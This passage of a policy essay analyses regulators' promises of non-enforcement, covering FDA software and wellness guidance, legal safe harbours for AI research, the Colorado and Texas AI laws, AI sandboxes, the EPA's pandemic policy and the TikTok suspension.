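In 2022 the FDA read the third condition to mean that software must offer a list of options. Critics objected that the statute did not require this, and that sometimes only one option is medically appropriate. In 2026 the agency kept its reading but promised not to enforce the device rules when only one option is appropriate. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, could not see why the agency had not changed its interpretation instead. They noted that it remains free to withdraw the promise.

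One of the FDA's examples is software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, for a doctor to consider. The maker can sell it without FDA review. If the software predicts a heart problem within the next 24 hours, it needs review, because the FDA believes that a doctor who has to act quickly may be unable to check the reasoning behind a recommendation. The FDA does not say how far ahead the predicted problem must be for the software to avoid review, so the maker of a tool that predicts risk over the next month can't be sure whether it needs review.

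Whether a device qualifies as a wellness product depends partly on how it takes measurements. According to Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026), a wearable that estimates blood glucose to show how food affects the body can qualify if its maker warns people with diabetes or pre-diabetes not to use it. A wearable that takes the reading with tiny needles cannot qualify, even if its maker advertises it the same way.

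The new wellness policy reversed a position the FDA had taken six months earlier. In July 2025 the agency sent a warning letter to WHOOP, which makes a fitness wearable, over a feature that estimated blood pressure. The agency cited the company's claim of "medical grade" insights, according to the National Law Review, and argued that any blood pressure estimate is inherently tied to diagnosing disease. Under the 2026 guidance, a non-invasive product may estimate blood pressure if its maker presents it solely as a wellness product and it meets further conditions. Gonzalez and Newberger think this may help smaller companies. In their experience, when cautious firms asked the agency for advice, it told them their products were medical devices, while large technology companies sold similar features without asking.

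### The safety objections

Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said the changes would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". He also gave a practical reason for leaving alone tools that simply provide information, such as ChatGPT, saying "we're not going to outrun that lion". The agency would guard against major safety concerns instead of acting on a single wrong answer, he said, according to Pharmaceutical Executive (2026).

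Gonzalez and Newberger agree that the FDA had been too strict with some low-risk software, but they question whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety. Software that gives doctors risk scores can endanger patients if nobody has properly tested it. If a program puts a patient's risk of a heart attack at 4% when it is really 12%, the doctor can see the patient's weight, smoking history and blood pressure but cannot tell from them that the program has combined them wrongly. The doctor's review therefore protects best against obvious mistakes, and premarket review exists partly to catch the others.

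The FDA has tried to limit this danger by insisting that recommendations rest on "well-understood and accepted sources", such as clinical guidelines. It requires makers of wellness products to validate any figures that resemble clinical measurements, but their own testing can be enough. RAPS's *Experts question need for more regulatory scrutiny of digital wellness devices* reports that two papers in the medical journal JAMA suggest that low-risk digital health products may need closer oversight.

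The FDA also made these changes without first asking for public comment. Covington does not consider the guidance on software for professionals a fundamental deregulatory shift, because the agency kept many of its existing policies. The guidance never mentions AI, although Makary presented it as an AI measure. It also does not cover chatbots that advise patients directly.

The FDA (2026) opened that question in August by asking for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper would assess risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong answer would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, which represents businesses, supports the idea but wants the agency to refine it.

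The FDA also plans a pilot called TEMPO, in which it will choose digital health devices for use in a Medicare programme and refrain from enforcing some rules while it gathers data on how the devices perform. The Congressional Research Service notes that the data may help the agency judge their risks and benefits. The pilot is more demanding than the FDA's approach to low-risk software, since most makers of that software give the agency no such data in return for non-enforcement.

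### Research that companies did not authorise

People who look for flaws in companies' systems need protection from the companies as well as from the government. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, and security researchers often work without the owner's permission. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors they should decline to charge anyone who intended to do good-faith security research and whose conduct was consistent with that intent.

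To meet the department's definition, a person must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. They must work in a way designed to avoid harming anyone, and must use what they learn mainly to make that kind of system, or its users, safer. Someone who finds a flaw and then extorts money from the owner does not qualify, even if they call the work research. Prosecutors must also consult the department's computer crime specialists before charging anyone under the Act.

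The instruction is firmer than the Ogden memo, which advised prosecutors on where to focus their resources in cannabis cases, but like the memo it creates no rights that a defendant can use in court. States can still prosecute under their own computer crime laws, and the federal Act lets companies sue for losses of $5,000 or more.

AI research fits the policy imperfectly. A researcher testing whether a chatbot gives worse advice to women than to men is looking for bias, which may not count as a "security flaw". The researcher's risk of prosecution is probably low anyway, because the policy also tells prosecutors not to bring cases over mere breaches of a website's terms of service. The company can still close the researcher's account, which may end the project.

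In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies for a legal safe harbour, meaning a promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows a company's rules for reporting flaws. They also asked for a technical safe harbour, which would protect such researchers from losing their accounts. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

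People who want to misuse a model could claim to be researchers. A legal safe harbour handles this fairly well, because a court can judge afterwards whether someone met the conditions. Account suspensions are harder, since a company may have to act within minutes on limited evidence. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggested that universities or other independent bodies could vet researchers in advance, rather than companies, which could favour researchers they expected to be friendly.

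Some companies have adopted parts of the proposal. After seeing an early draft of it, OpenAI extended its protection for security researchers to some research on model safety. Developers that signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice promised not to retaliate, legally or technically, against outside evaluators who meet its conditions. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people for reporting flaws, published a standard promise that companies can adopt to cover AI research as well as conventional security work.

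In October 2024 the US Copyright Office rejected researchers' request for an exemption from a 1998 law that forbids people to bypass digital locks on copyrighted works. The researchers wanted to study bias and other problems in generative AI, and the Justice Department's computer crime specialists supported the exemption. The Copyright Office thought the main obstacles to the research were companies' terms of service and account bans, which an exemption would not remove. This reasoning strengthens the case for a technical safe harbour, which only the companies can easily provide.

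Portugal has given security researchers firmer protection than the Justice Department has. In December 2025, Portugal changed its cybercrime law so that research meeting strict conditions is not punishable. Researchers must, for example, promptly report what they find and must not seek payment beyond their normal professional income. A Portuguese researcher who meets the conditions has committed no offence, so a new government could not prosecute the work later. But the law was written for security flaws, so it too may not cover research on bias.

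### Defence, presumption and immunity

Legislatures can protect firms that follow a standard in three main ways, which differ in what each side has to prove. Suppose a state sues an employer because its hiring software discriminates against older applicants.

| Protection | What happens in court | When the employer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative defence | The state proves a violation, and the employer must then prove that it met the conditions for the defence | It cannot prove one of the conditions |
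| Rebuttable presumption | The court assumes that the employer took reasonable care | The state proves that it was careless |
| Immunity | The employer shows that it belongs to the protected group, which ends the case | It falls outside the group or the immunity's limits |

An affirmative defence therefore gives a firm a strong reason to keep records, because it can lose the case without them. A rebuttable presumption shifts the burden of proof to the state, which may know little about how the firm built or tested its software. Immunity can protect even a careless firm from liability.

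Colorado's AI Act of 2024, the first comprehensive state law on AI, required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. It presumed that they had done so if they met its detailed duties. It also gave an affirmative defence to a firm that found and fixed a violation itself and followed a recognised risk framework, as DCI Consulting's *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act* describes. One such framework came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes voluntary technical standards.

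Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, has a similar defence. A firm is not liable if it discovers its own violation through testing, through feedback or by following state agencies' guidelines. It is also not liable if it discovers the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's framework for generative AI or another recognised framework. The law also presumes that a defendant used reasonable care. Only the attorney general can sue, and must first give the firm 60 days to fix the problem. Each violation that cannot be fixed carries a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000.

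The Texas defence probably matters less than it seems. The law forbids firms to develop or use AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and unequal results alone do not prove intent. A firm whose model disadvantages older applicants by accident has not broken this law and does not need the defence, while one that discriminates on purpose is unlikely to learn of it through an internal review. Following the framework may be most useful as evidence that a firm did not intend to discriminate.

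### Colorado's law before it begins

Colorado's first AI law never took effect. Legislators had already postponed it to 30 June 2026 when xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on 9 April to block it. xAI argued, among other things, that the law would force developers to change their models' answers to suit the state's views. The US Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, in its first attempt to invalidate a state AI law under a December 2025 executive order, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026).

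Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, then stated in a joint motion with xAI and the Justice Department, quoted by StateScoop, that he did not intend to enforce the act, or any law replacing it, until he had finished writing rules. On 27 April a federal magistrate judge, Cyrus Chung, turned this agreement into an order barring Weiser from investigating or penalising violations that occurred up to 14 days after the court ruled on a motion that xAI planned to file, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

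A court order protects companies much better than a press release like the one Commerce issued about chip exports. It binds the attorney general's office, so a successor cannot simply change the policy, and it permanently covers violations committed during the protected period.

On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) describes. The new law covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and insurance. Companies must tell people that they use such a tool, explain its role after an unfavourable decision, let people correct wrong data, and offer human review where commercially reasonable. They no longer have to run a risk management programme or assess their systems' impact. The new law also drops the defence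 for following a framework, according to GLACIS (2026), which sells AI compliance services.

Until 2030, the new law instead requires the attorney general to give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action, if he thinks it can be fixed. He can skip this step if the violation was knowing or repeated. A company that forgot to notify 500 rejected applicants could send the notices late, but by then some applicants may have missed the chance to ask for a review while the job was still open.

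The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave that date on 20 November. Judge Chung's order also covers replacement laws passed in the same legislative session. Read literally, it would also protect violations in January if xAI filed its new motion by the 11 June deadline and the court had not ruled on it by January.

Weiser also made a looser promise of leniency in October, when he wrote alongside his draft rules that he would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this statement is not binding and does not define "egregious and intentional". He asked Weiser either to delay the duties for at least 12 months after publishing the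 final rules or to write his enforcement policy into those rules. The objection is strong because Weiser has reached his term limit and a successor takes over in January, days after the law is due to start.

The privacy group EPIC and two allies, by contrast, asked Weiser for stronger rules, as EPIC reported in October. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, EPIC objects that the law exempts many of the industries most likely to use these tools and that only the attorney general can enforce it. His priorities are unusually important because if he ignores a missing notice, the person who should have received it cannot sue over it, though people can still bring discrimination claims under other laws.

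### Sandboxes in Utah and Texas

A sandbox gives a company temporary relief from particular rules while it tests a product under supervision. The consumer finance bureau ran one at the federal level. Utah created one for AI in 2024, under which a company negotiates an agreement with the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The agreement lasts up to a year, can be renewed once, and may include reduced fines or time to correct a violation before the state imposes a penalty.

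Utah's agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company, shows how far such relief can go. Under a pilot announced in January 2026, the company's AI can renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines without a doctor approving each one. Doctors first had to review 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and the pilot excludes drugs such as opioid painkillers. The American Medical Association warned that leaving doctors out could endanger patients. Utah can relax its own rules on who may practise medicine but cannot waive federal device law. According to Covington, the FDA's January guidance does not directly address AI-generated prescription renewals.

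Texas lets participants test AI systems for up to 36 months. During a test, the attorney general and state agencies may not punish a participant for breaking a rule the state has waived. The state cannot waive the AI law's central prohibitions, including the ban on intentional discrimination. Participants must report every quarter on how their systems perform and what risks they have found.

Both states give companies regulatory relief in exchange for information. A sandbox suits a product that existing rules forbid outright, like Doctronic's, but a company whose product is already legal has little to gain from supervision.

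### Whether a framework reduces harm

NIST's framework describes how a company can assign responsibility for AI risks, identify them, measure them and decide how to handle them. It sets no minimum level of accuracy or fairness. Similarly, auditors can certify a company's management process under ISO/IEC 42001, the main international standard for managing AI, but not the performance of its models. Upstart and its monitor could both have followed NIST's framework and still disagreed about how much accuracy to give up for fairness.

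An affirmative defence based on a framework could lead courts to accept a company's paperwork without checking whether its safeguards work, particularly if the state lacks the expertise to examine the company's models. The sociologist Lauren Edelman found that American employers responded to civil rights law by adopting anti-discrimination policies and complaint procedures, and that judges increasingly treated these as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they worked.

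Evidence from workplace safety is more encouraging. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?*, studied American workplaces certified under an international safety standard that also concerned management processes. Safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification, which would have made the standard look effective even if it did nothing. But injuries and illnesses also fell by about 20% after certification. AI may be a harder case because software discrimination is much harder to notice than a workplace injury. No study appears to have made a similar comparison for AI frameworks.

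The better argument for these defences is that they can encourage companies to look for problems. An employer that tests its hiring software and discovers that it disadvantages women has created evidence that a plaintiff could use against it, which gives employers a reason not to test. A defence can counter this incentive if it protects companies that look for problems and fix them. Colorado's repealed version required companies to do both and to follow the framework, so a company would have had to show what it found and what it changed. Texas's defence requires a company to discover the violation but does not expressly require a fix, although the 60 days the company has to correct the problem partly make up for that.

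## Predictability, capture and legitimacy compared across the cases

The table compares thirteen promises to hold back from enforcing a law. In the last, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said in March 2020 that it did not expect to penalise facilities that could not monitor their pollution because of the pandemic. Researchers have tried to measure how that promise affected companies' conduct, but nobody appears to have tried this for the AI promises.

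| Promise | Who made it, and to whom | Conditions | End | Who could still act | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannabis memos | Justice Department, advising prosecutors about state-approved suppliers | Compliance with state law and eight federal priorities | None | Private plaintiffs, tax officials, later prosecutors | Sessions withdrew them in 2018; no general crackdown followed |
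| DACA | Homeland Security, to each successful applicant | Age, residence, schooling, criminal record | Two years, renewable | The department itself; states suing to end the programme | The Supreme Court blocked withdrawal in 2020; renewals now take months |
| SEC letters on shareholder proposals | SEC staff, to the company that asked | Facts as described | None | The Commission and shareholders | Staff stopped examining requests in 2025; six shareholders sued |
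| Upstart's letters | Consumer finance bureau, to one lender | Test results and notice of model changes | Three years, renewed once | States, private plaintiffs, other agencies | Upstart gave up the second letter in 2022 |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Commerce Department, to every exporter | None | None | A later Commerce Department | Commerce repealed the rule after 18 months |
| Rytr set-aside | FTC, to one company | None | None | States, under their own laws | Still stands |
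| Age checks | FTC, to general and mixed-audience sites | Six, mostly about handling data | When the FTC amends the rule or withdraws the statement | State attorneys general | Still in force |
| Low-risk medical software | FDA, to makers of qualifying products | Limits on what a product does and claims | None | Injured patients | The FDA loosened its terms in 2026 |
| Korea's AI Basic Act | Science ministry, to all companies covered | None | January 2027 at the earliest | The ministry in extreme cases; the data protection regulator | Employers have asked for more time |
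| EU code of practice | European Commission, to developers that signed | Good-faith work on the code's commitments | August 2026 | The Commission, once it could impose fines | No known fines so far |
| Colorado's first AI law | Attorney general, under a court order | None | 14 days after a ruling on xAI's motion | People with claims under other laws | Legislators replaced the law |
| TikTok statute | President and attorney general, to app stores and hosts | None | Renewed repeatedly until January 2026 | A later attorney general | A sale made further renewals unnecessary |
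| EPA pandemic policy | EPA, to facilities the pandemic affected | The pandemic caused the lapse, and the facility kept records | None at first, then August 2020 | States and citizens' groups | The EPA ended it but said it would not penalise earlier lapses |

The table leaves out New York City's hiring law, because the city never promised anything about it, and Commerce's dealings with Anthropic, because they began with a restriction. Authorities have ended few of these promises early, so most of the evidence about withdrawal comes from cannabis, immigration and the SEC.

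### Whether people should be able to rely on a promise

Predictability is how well a regulated party can foresee how officials will treat its conduct, now and after a change of government. The value of a promise of non-enforcement after a change of government depends on whether courts will hold the new officials to it. Price argues in *Reliance on Nonenforcement* that courts generally should not. In his view, officials may overlook past violations but may not excuse future ones, and people who accept an invitation to break the law "must do so at their peril".

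He admits this can be very unfair. In 2012 a federal judge in Montana wrote that officials had convinced people they could enter the medical marijuana business "without fear of federal criminal consequences", but still rejected the defence. Courts have been more generous when officials said the conduct itself was legal. The Supreme Court extended *Raley v. Ohio* in 1965 to protesters police had allowed to demonstrate across the street from a courthouse, and in 1973 to a company that wanted to show that an agency's long-standing reading of a pollution law had misled it.

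Price would add some protections. The most important one for AI limits how the government can use what people disclose to it, since without such a limit a well-advised company will tell the regulator as little as possible. DACA applicants told the government where they lived, and Price would stop it from using that information to deport them. Take Care's *When Due Process Reliance Defenses May Bar Enforcement* applies the same idea to what cannabis companies report to state regulators. The federal government could still prosecute the companies, but only with evidence it had gathered itself. By this reasoning, the consumer finance bureau could later sue Upstart but could not build its case on the test results Upstart supplied under its letters.

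Price would also give people a defence once officials have openly left a law unenforced for long enough. Velikonja notes that Price proposes fifteen years. None of the AI promises has lasted nearly that long.

Fan, in *Legalization Conflicts and Reliance Defenses*, would go further and allow a defence whenever the officials in charge of enforcement expressly accept that another government has legalised the conduct. She argues that the officials who run the system should not lure people into a trap. This is persuasive for a small marijuana grower with a state licence, but less so for a large AI developer, whose lawyers will have read the disclaimer. Price, too, is most concerned about people without legal expertise.

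### Open promises and silent neglect

Osofsky (2015), in *The Case for Categorical Nonenforcement*, asks whether an authority should announce its restraint. Her example is the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which has far more tax law to enforce than its budget allows. The agency can announce that it will not enforce a provision, rank some issues above others, or leave the choice to individual agents. Some taxpayers escape the law under each method, so Osofsky compares an open announcement with the hidden neglect that would otherwise occur, whereas many constitutional scholars compare it with full enforcement.

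Osofsky tests the methods against three theories of why unelected agencies may make policy at all. One requires elected politicians to be able to control the agency, another requires public deliberation about the common good, and the third requires decisions to be rational, predictable and fair. An open announcement can help meet each requirement, though she does not claim that it always does, because politicians and the public can see it and senior officials would find it awkward to abandon.

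Comparing South Korea with New York City gives rough support to Osofsky's argument about accountability. The Korean ministry announced its grace period, so civil society groups could object, employers could ask for an extension, and every company knew the earliest date for fines. New York announced nothing, and only a state audit more than two years later showed how little the city was doing. But announcing a grace period also removes companies' uncertainty about whether they might be caught. In the deterrence model, it can therefore weaken the law more than unannounced non-enforcement does, even though it is fairer.

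Osofsky's argument, like Cox and Rodríguez's defence of the immigration programmes, is strongest when an agency could not have fully enforced the rule anyway. *Improving Categorical Non-Enforcement in the Tax System*, a later report from New York University's Tax Law Center, puts the cost of recent IRS non-enforcement decisions at about $8 billion. It also describes parties that deliberately delayed and spread confusion to undermine the rules. If they get more time as a result, other companies learn that they can benefit from not preparing. The Korean ministry faces the same risk if it extends its grace period for companies that have done nothing.

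Velikonja adds a problem that openness does not solve. When enforcement swings with each election, agencies retrain staff only to reassign them, and companies underinvest in compliance because the investment may be useful only until the next election. She also asks why the law should protect companies that expected leniency but not consumers who expected protection. Rejected loan applicants and job candidates have also relied on the law, usually without knowing how officials were enforcing it.

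### What happened when the EPA held back

On 26 March 2020 the EPA said it did not expect to seek penalties for missed monitoring, testing or reporting if it agreed the pandemic was the cause. According to the National Law Review, a facility had to make every effort to comply, limit the effects of any lapse and document what it had done. The policy applied retroactively from 13 March. The Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19* notes that it did not waive criminal liability for knowing violations that a facility could have avoided, or the duty to report spills.

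Few facilities openly claimed the relief. Susan Bodine, the EPA's head of enforcement, wrote that about 300 of more than 49,600 facilities with water discharge permits, or 0.6%, had used the policy's reporting code, according to The Hill's *350 facilities skip reporting water pollution under temporary EPA rule*. But *More Permission to Pollute*, by EDGI, a network that tracks environmental data, counted 16,550 facilities that filed water reports late or not at all. Only 325 had claimed the exemption. Some facilities miss deadlines every year, so this is weak evidence without the same count for 2019. It does suggest that formal claims are a poor measure of how many facilities stopped reporting on time.

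Persico and Johnson (2020), in *Deregulation in a Time of Pandemic*, studied air pollution directly. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, an EPA database of facilities that release toxic chemicals, to identify counties with at least six such facilities and counties with fewer but at least one that polluted the air. They compared daily fine-particle readings in the two groups from 24 February to 25 April 2020, adjusting for stay-at-home orders and distance travelled, as measured from mobile phones. After the policy began, fine-particle pollution in the more industrial counties rose by 0.82 micrograms per cubic metre relative to the others. The paper reports this increase as 12% in some passages and 9% in another.

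The readings came from public air monitors, so companies could not hide an increase by failing to report. But the comparison assumes that pollution in both groups of counties would have changed in the same way without the policy. The pandemic makes this doubtful, because the industrial counties had more factories and power plants, which may have kept running while traffic fell and offices closed. The study also cannot show which facilities polluted more or whether they broke their permits.

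The estimates for deaths are much less secure. The county COVID-19 data that Persico and Johnson used began on 22 March, which left only four days of deaths before the policy. In May 2020 they estimated that each extra microgram nearly doubled the daily death rate, so the 0.82 micrograms they had measured would mean roughly 75% more deaths in their model. Reilly (2020) reports in *Study of emissions and virus deaths implicates EPA policy* that by July their estimate was 19% more deaths and almost 39% more cases. The two death figures may not measure exactly the same thing, but a change this large within two months is a reason not to rely on either.

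Other research is consistent with this but doesn't establish the size of the effect. *Association of temporary Environmental Protection Agency regulation suspension with industrial economic viability* compares a few counties in California and finds that the oil industry may have polluted as much after the state's shutdown as before, possibly because of the suspension. The evidence was insufficient to draw a conclusion about manufacturing.

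A study led by researchers at Penn State avoids the pandemic's effects by examining the 35-day federal government shutdown of 2018–19. Coal-fired power plants increased their daily particle emissions while EPA staff were on furlough. No official had promised the plants anything, so the study shows that companies respond to weaker monitoring, but it doesn't show that they respond to announcements.

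The TikTok case provides clearer evidence of an announcement's effect than any of these studies. When Apple and Google restored the app, the statute had not changed, and the main difference was the government's promise.

The EPA policy also shows that suspending duties to monitor and report removes some of the records officials would need to judge whether the suspension did harm. Korea's decision to defer most investigations creates a similar gap in the evidence.

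### When waiting is worth the cost

A regulator is captured when its choices come to serve the interests of the firms it regulates. A decision to hold back may look like capture even when the regulator has a good public reason for it. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research organisation that applies economics to policy, offers such a reason for AI. It argues that regulators know too little about how AI will develop to write detailed rules, and that a bad rule imposes costs that nobody can recover. ICLE recommends "strategic forbearance", in which regulators apply existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety while they collect evidence.

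An example shows when this works. Suppose complying with a rule would cost an industry an unrecoverable $100 million, and there is a 50% chance that the technology is dangerous. If it is dangerous, the rule would prevent $240 million of harm, $40 million of it in the first year. If it is safe, the rule would prevent nothing.

| The regulator's choice | Expected harm prevented | Expected cost | Expected gain |
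|---|---|---|---|
| Impose the rule now | $120 million | $100 million | $20 million |
| Wait a year, learn the truth, and act only if the technology is dangerous | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, and then impose the rule | $100 million | $100 million | Nothing |

Waiting is better than acting now only if the regulator learns something. Even with perfect information, waiting would be worse if the harm in the first year exceeded $100 million. The case for waiting is also weaker when the harm is hard to reverse, as when a chip reaches a buyer who should not have it and Commerce cannot recall it.

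ICLE's main precedent is a 2004 law on commercial human spaceflight. The law largely barred the Federal Aviation Administration from writing passenger safety rules unless a serious incident occurred. The agency still licensed launches and protected the general public. Companies had to warn passengers in writing, and injured people could sue. ICLE credits the law with enabling reusable rockets and private space stations.

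That claim is hard to assess, because much of the industry grew by launching satellites and working for NASA, activities that the ban on passenger rules did not directly affect. The law is a good example of restraint with conditions, but it also shows how a waiting period can outlast its planned end. Congress meant the ban to end in 2012 but has extended it several times, most recently to 2028.

The AI promises differ greatly in how much the regulator learned from them. Upstart had to report its results, as companies in the Texas sandbox must, but Commerce asked exporters for nothing when it suspended the AI Diffusion Rule. ICLE's argument therefore supports the Upstart and Texas arrangements much better than it supports suspending the chip rule.

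### Who gets the relief

Velikonja, by contrast, warns that quiet relief favours firms with access to officials. A small competitor may keep paying to comply with a rule that better-connected firms know nobody is enforcing.

The EPA policy shows how hard it is to prove that access mattered. According to Grist's *The EPA cut back enforcement during COVID*, the head of the American Petroleum Institute, the main oil industry group, wrote to President Trump asking for relief from routine monitoring and reporting. The EPA announced its policy six days later. But the pandemic gave the agency an obvious reason to act, and the policy offered the same terms to every industry.

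Regulators can guard against favouritism, but each safeguard has a price.

| Danger | Safeguard | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A firm gets relief that its rivals never hear about | Publish applications and decisions | Applicants reveal their plans, so fewer apply |
| Relief gives one firm an advantage | Offer the same terms to all comparable firms | Less reward for applying first |
| The regulator hears only from those who want relief | Invite public comments | Delay |
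| Firms lobby to keep extending the relief | Let only the legislature move the end date | The date may arrive before the guidance is ready |
| The regulator waits without learning | Require test results and incident reports | Paperwork for firms, and expert staff to read it |
| Officials use the threat of withdrawal as leverage | State the grounds for withdrawal in advance | Less freedom to respond to surprises |

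Delay can defeat the purpose of individual relief. In January 2018 General Motors asked for an exemption from vehicle safety standards for a self-driving car. ICLE reports that the regulator took 15 months just to ask for public comments, and the company withdrew the request in 2020 without a decision. The consumer finance bureau's strict policy of January 2025 would have risked similar delays.

An authority can avoid much of this by publishing conditions that any company can meet without applying, as the FTC did for age checks. A small website can then get the same protection as Google without hiring a lawyer who knows the commissioners. But the authority has to know in advance which conditions will protect the public. The FTC could say what a site should do with a child's data, but the consumer finance bureau never decided how much accuracy a lender must give up for a fairer model.

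### Who made the choice, and whether anyone could see it

The legitimacy of a decision not to enforce depends on whether someone with the authority to make it did so for public reasons, and whether others could challenge it. Velikonja is most concerned about large shifts in enforcement that agencies do not admit to. The consumer finance bureau brought 66 enforcement actions in the year to March 2017, but only one in the months after a new acting director took over in November 2017. The SEC reached settlements of at least $1 million with 42 Wall Street firms in 2016. In the first six months of the Trump administration it did so with six, and five of those cases had begun under Obama. The SEC's leaders denied that anything had changed, and Velikonja accepts that the numbers alone do not prove a secret policy.

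She does not want judges to fix this, because an agency ordered to enforce a law can always say that it lacked money or found no violations. She wants agencies to publish raw enforcement data along with their reasons, so that outsiders can check the reasons against the data. Agencies pick their own measures of success and tend to choose ones they can manipulate.

Kate Andrias, a law professor who served on President Obama's White House staff, focuses on the president's part in these choices. In Price's summary, Andrias describes "presidential enforcement", in which recent administrations have used enforcement more openly, deliberately and centrally as a tool of policy. This can make enforcement more accountable to voters, but also more political. Andrias wants presidents to disclose their influence over enforcement. Her proposal complements Velikonja's, since an agency could publish complete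 figures without revealing that the White House had asked for a change in enforcement.

The FTC's Rytr decision does fairly well by both standards. The White House had published its instruction to review AI cases, and the FTC published its reasons, so critics could examine the weak points. The handling of frontier models does much worse, because the administration has not published the framework it applies.

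### TikTok after the Supreme Court upheld the law

TikTok is a harder test for disclosure, because the most important fact was public from the start. The Supreme Court upheld the divestment law on 17 January 2025, two days before it took effect. President Trump then suspended enforcement by executive order, so voters knew who had made the choice, as Andrias would want. The letters to companies stayed private until July, when they were released after a freedom of information request. Lawfare lists ten recipients, including Oracle, T-Mobile and LG.

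The Department of Justice's letters show how far the promise went beyond ordinary discretion. On 4 April the president directed the attorney general to tell each company that it had not violated the statute. She did so the next day, citing her own "review of the facts and circumstances". Her letters also covered the period until 19 June, so the department gave up claims over things Apple and Google had not yet done. Price says officials may not waive claims in advance.

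Bondi told the companies that they were acting legally, so they have a better claim to rely on her letters than cannabis suppliers had to rely on the Cole memo. A court might still find their reliance unreasonable, because the statute was clear and the Supreme Court had just upheld it.

The letters also reduced the chance that anyone else would test the promise. They said that only the attorney general could enforce the statute, and that the department would intervene in lawsuits if necessary to protect that power.

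The administration defended non-enforcement on constitutional grounds rather than by claiming a shortage of resources. Bondi argued that a sudden shutdown would interfere with the president's constitutional duties in national security and foreign affairs, and that the statute should be read to avoid this. Rozenshtein answers that the Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce. The Supreme Court has let a president override a statute in foreign affairs, but that was a narrow case about which country to name in the passports of people born in Jerusalem. Courts reinterpret a statute to avoid a constitutional conflict only if its wording is ambiguous, and this one set out exactly when the president could delay it. Bondi's reasoning would also let a president set aside sanctions or trade laws.

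The EPA took a much narrower view of its powers in 2020. When critics accused it of suspending environmental law, Bodine denied this, saying, "I don't have authority to do that" (*EPA's relaxed enforcement of pollution reporting due to COVID-19 ends in August*, 2020).

The best defence of the TikTok suspension is that it spared users a sudden shutdown and led to a deal close to what Congress had wanted. In January 2026 a joint venture took over the American business, leaving ByteDance with just under 20%. But Congress had also set a time limit for a sale, and the president replaced it with his own. Rozenshtein also raises the suspicion that the suspension served a major campaign donor with a large stake in ByteDance. Nobody has shown this, but the administration set no conditions or criteria that anyone could use to check it.

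Disclosure did not lead to a remedy. Publishing a decision lets people contest it, but someone with power still has to be willing to do so. Velikonja concedes that congressional oversight may be weak when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, as it did throughout the suspension.

### What separates the better cases from the worse

The FTC's policy on age checks and the European Commission's leniency towards developers that signed its code rank highest overall. Both authorities published their terms in advance, offered them to every company in the same position, and asked for something that served the law's purpose. They also tied the end of their leniency to an event companies could watch for, such as an amended rule or the start of the Commission's power to impose fines.

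The TikTok and chip suspensions had no conditions and no dependable end. Commerce also didn't say exactly what it had suspended, so exporters were arguing over a 2023 licence requirement a year later. Each suspension protected companies well as long as the same officials stayed in charge, which is the kind of predictability a promise can most easily provide. Upstart's letters fall in between because they produced information and had an end date, but covered one company on terms its rivals could not see.

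Some cases do not follow this pattern. The cannabis memos gave companies almost no legal protection and had no end date, but withdrawing them did little damage because by then the industry was too large and popular to prosecute. DACA had clear conditions, individual applications and more protection from the courts than any of the AI promises. Yet its recipients are among the most exposed, because they lack political power, gave the government their addresses and depend on it to renew their permits on time.

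The EPA's policy was narrow and conditional, and the agency said in advance how it would treat lapses after the policy ended. The policy may still have increased pollution. Colorado's attorney general gave companies the firmest protection, through a court order that also bound his successors. But he agreed to the order with xAI and the federal government, and the people the law was meant to protect from discrimination were not parties.
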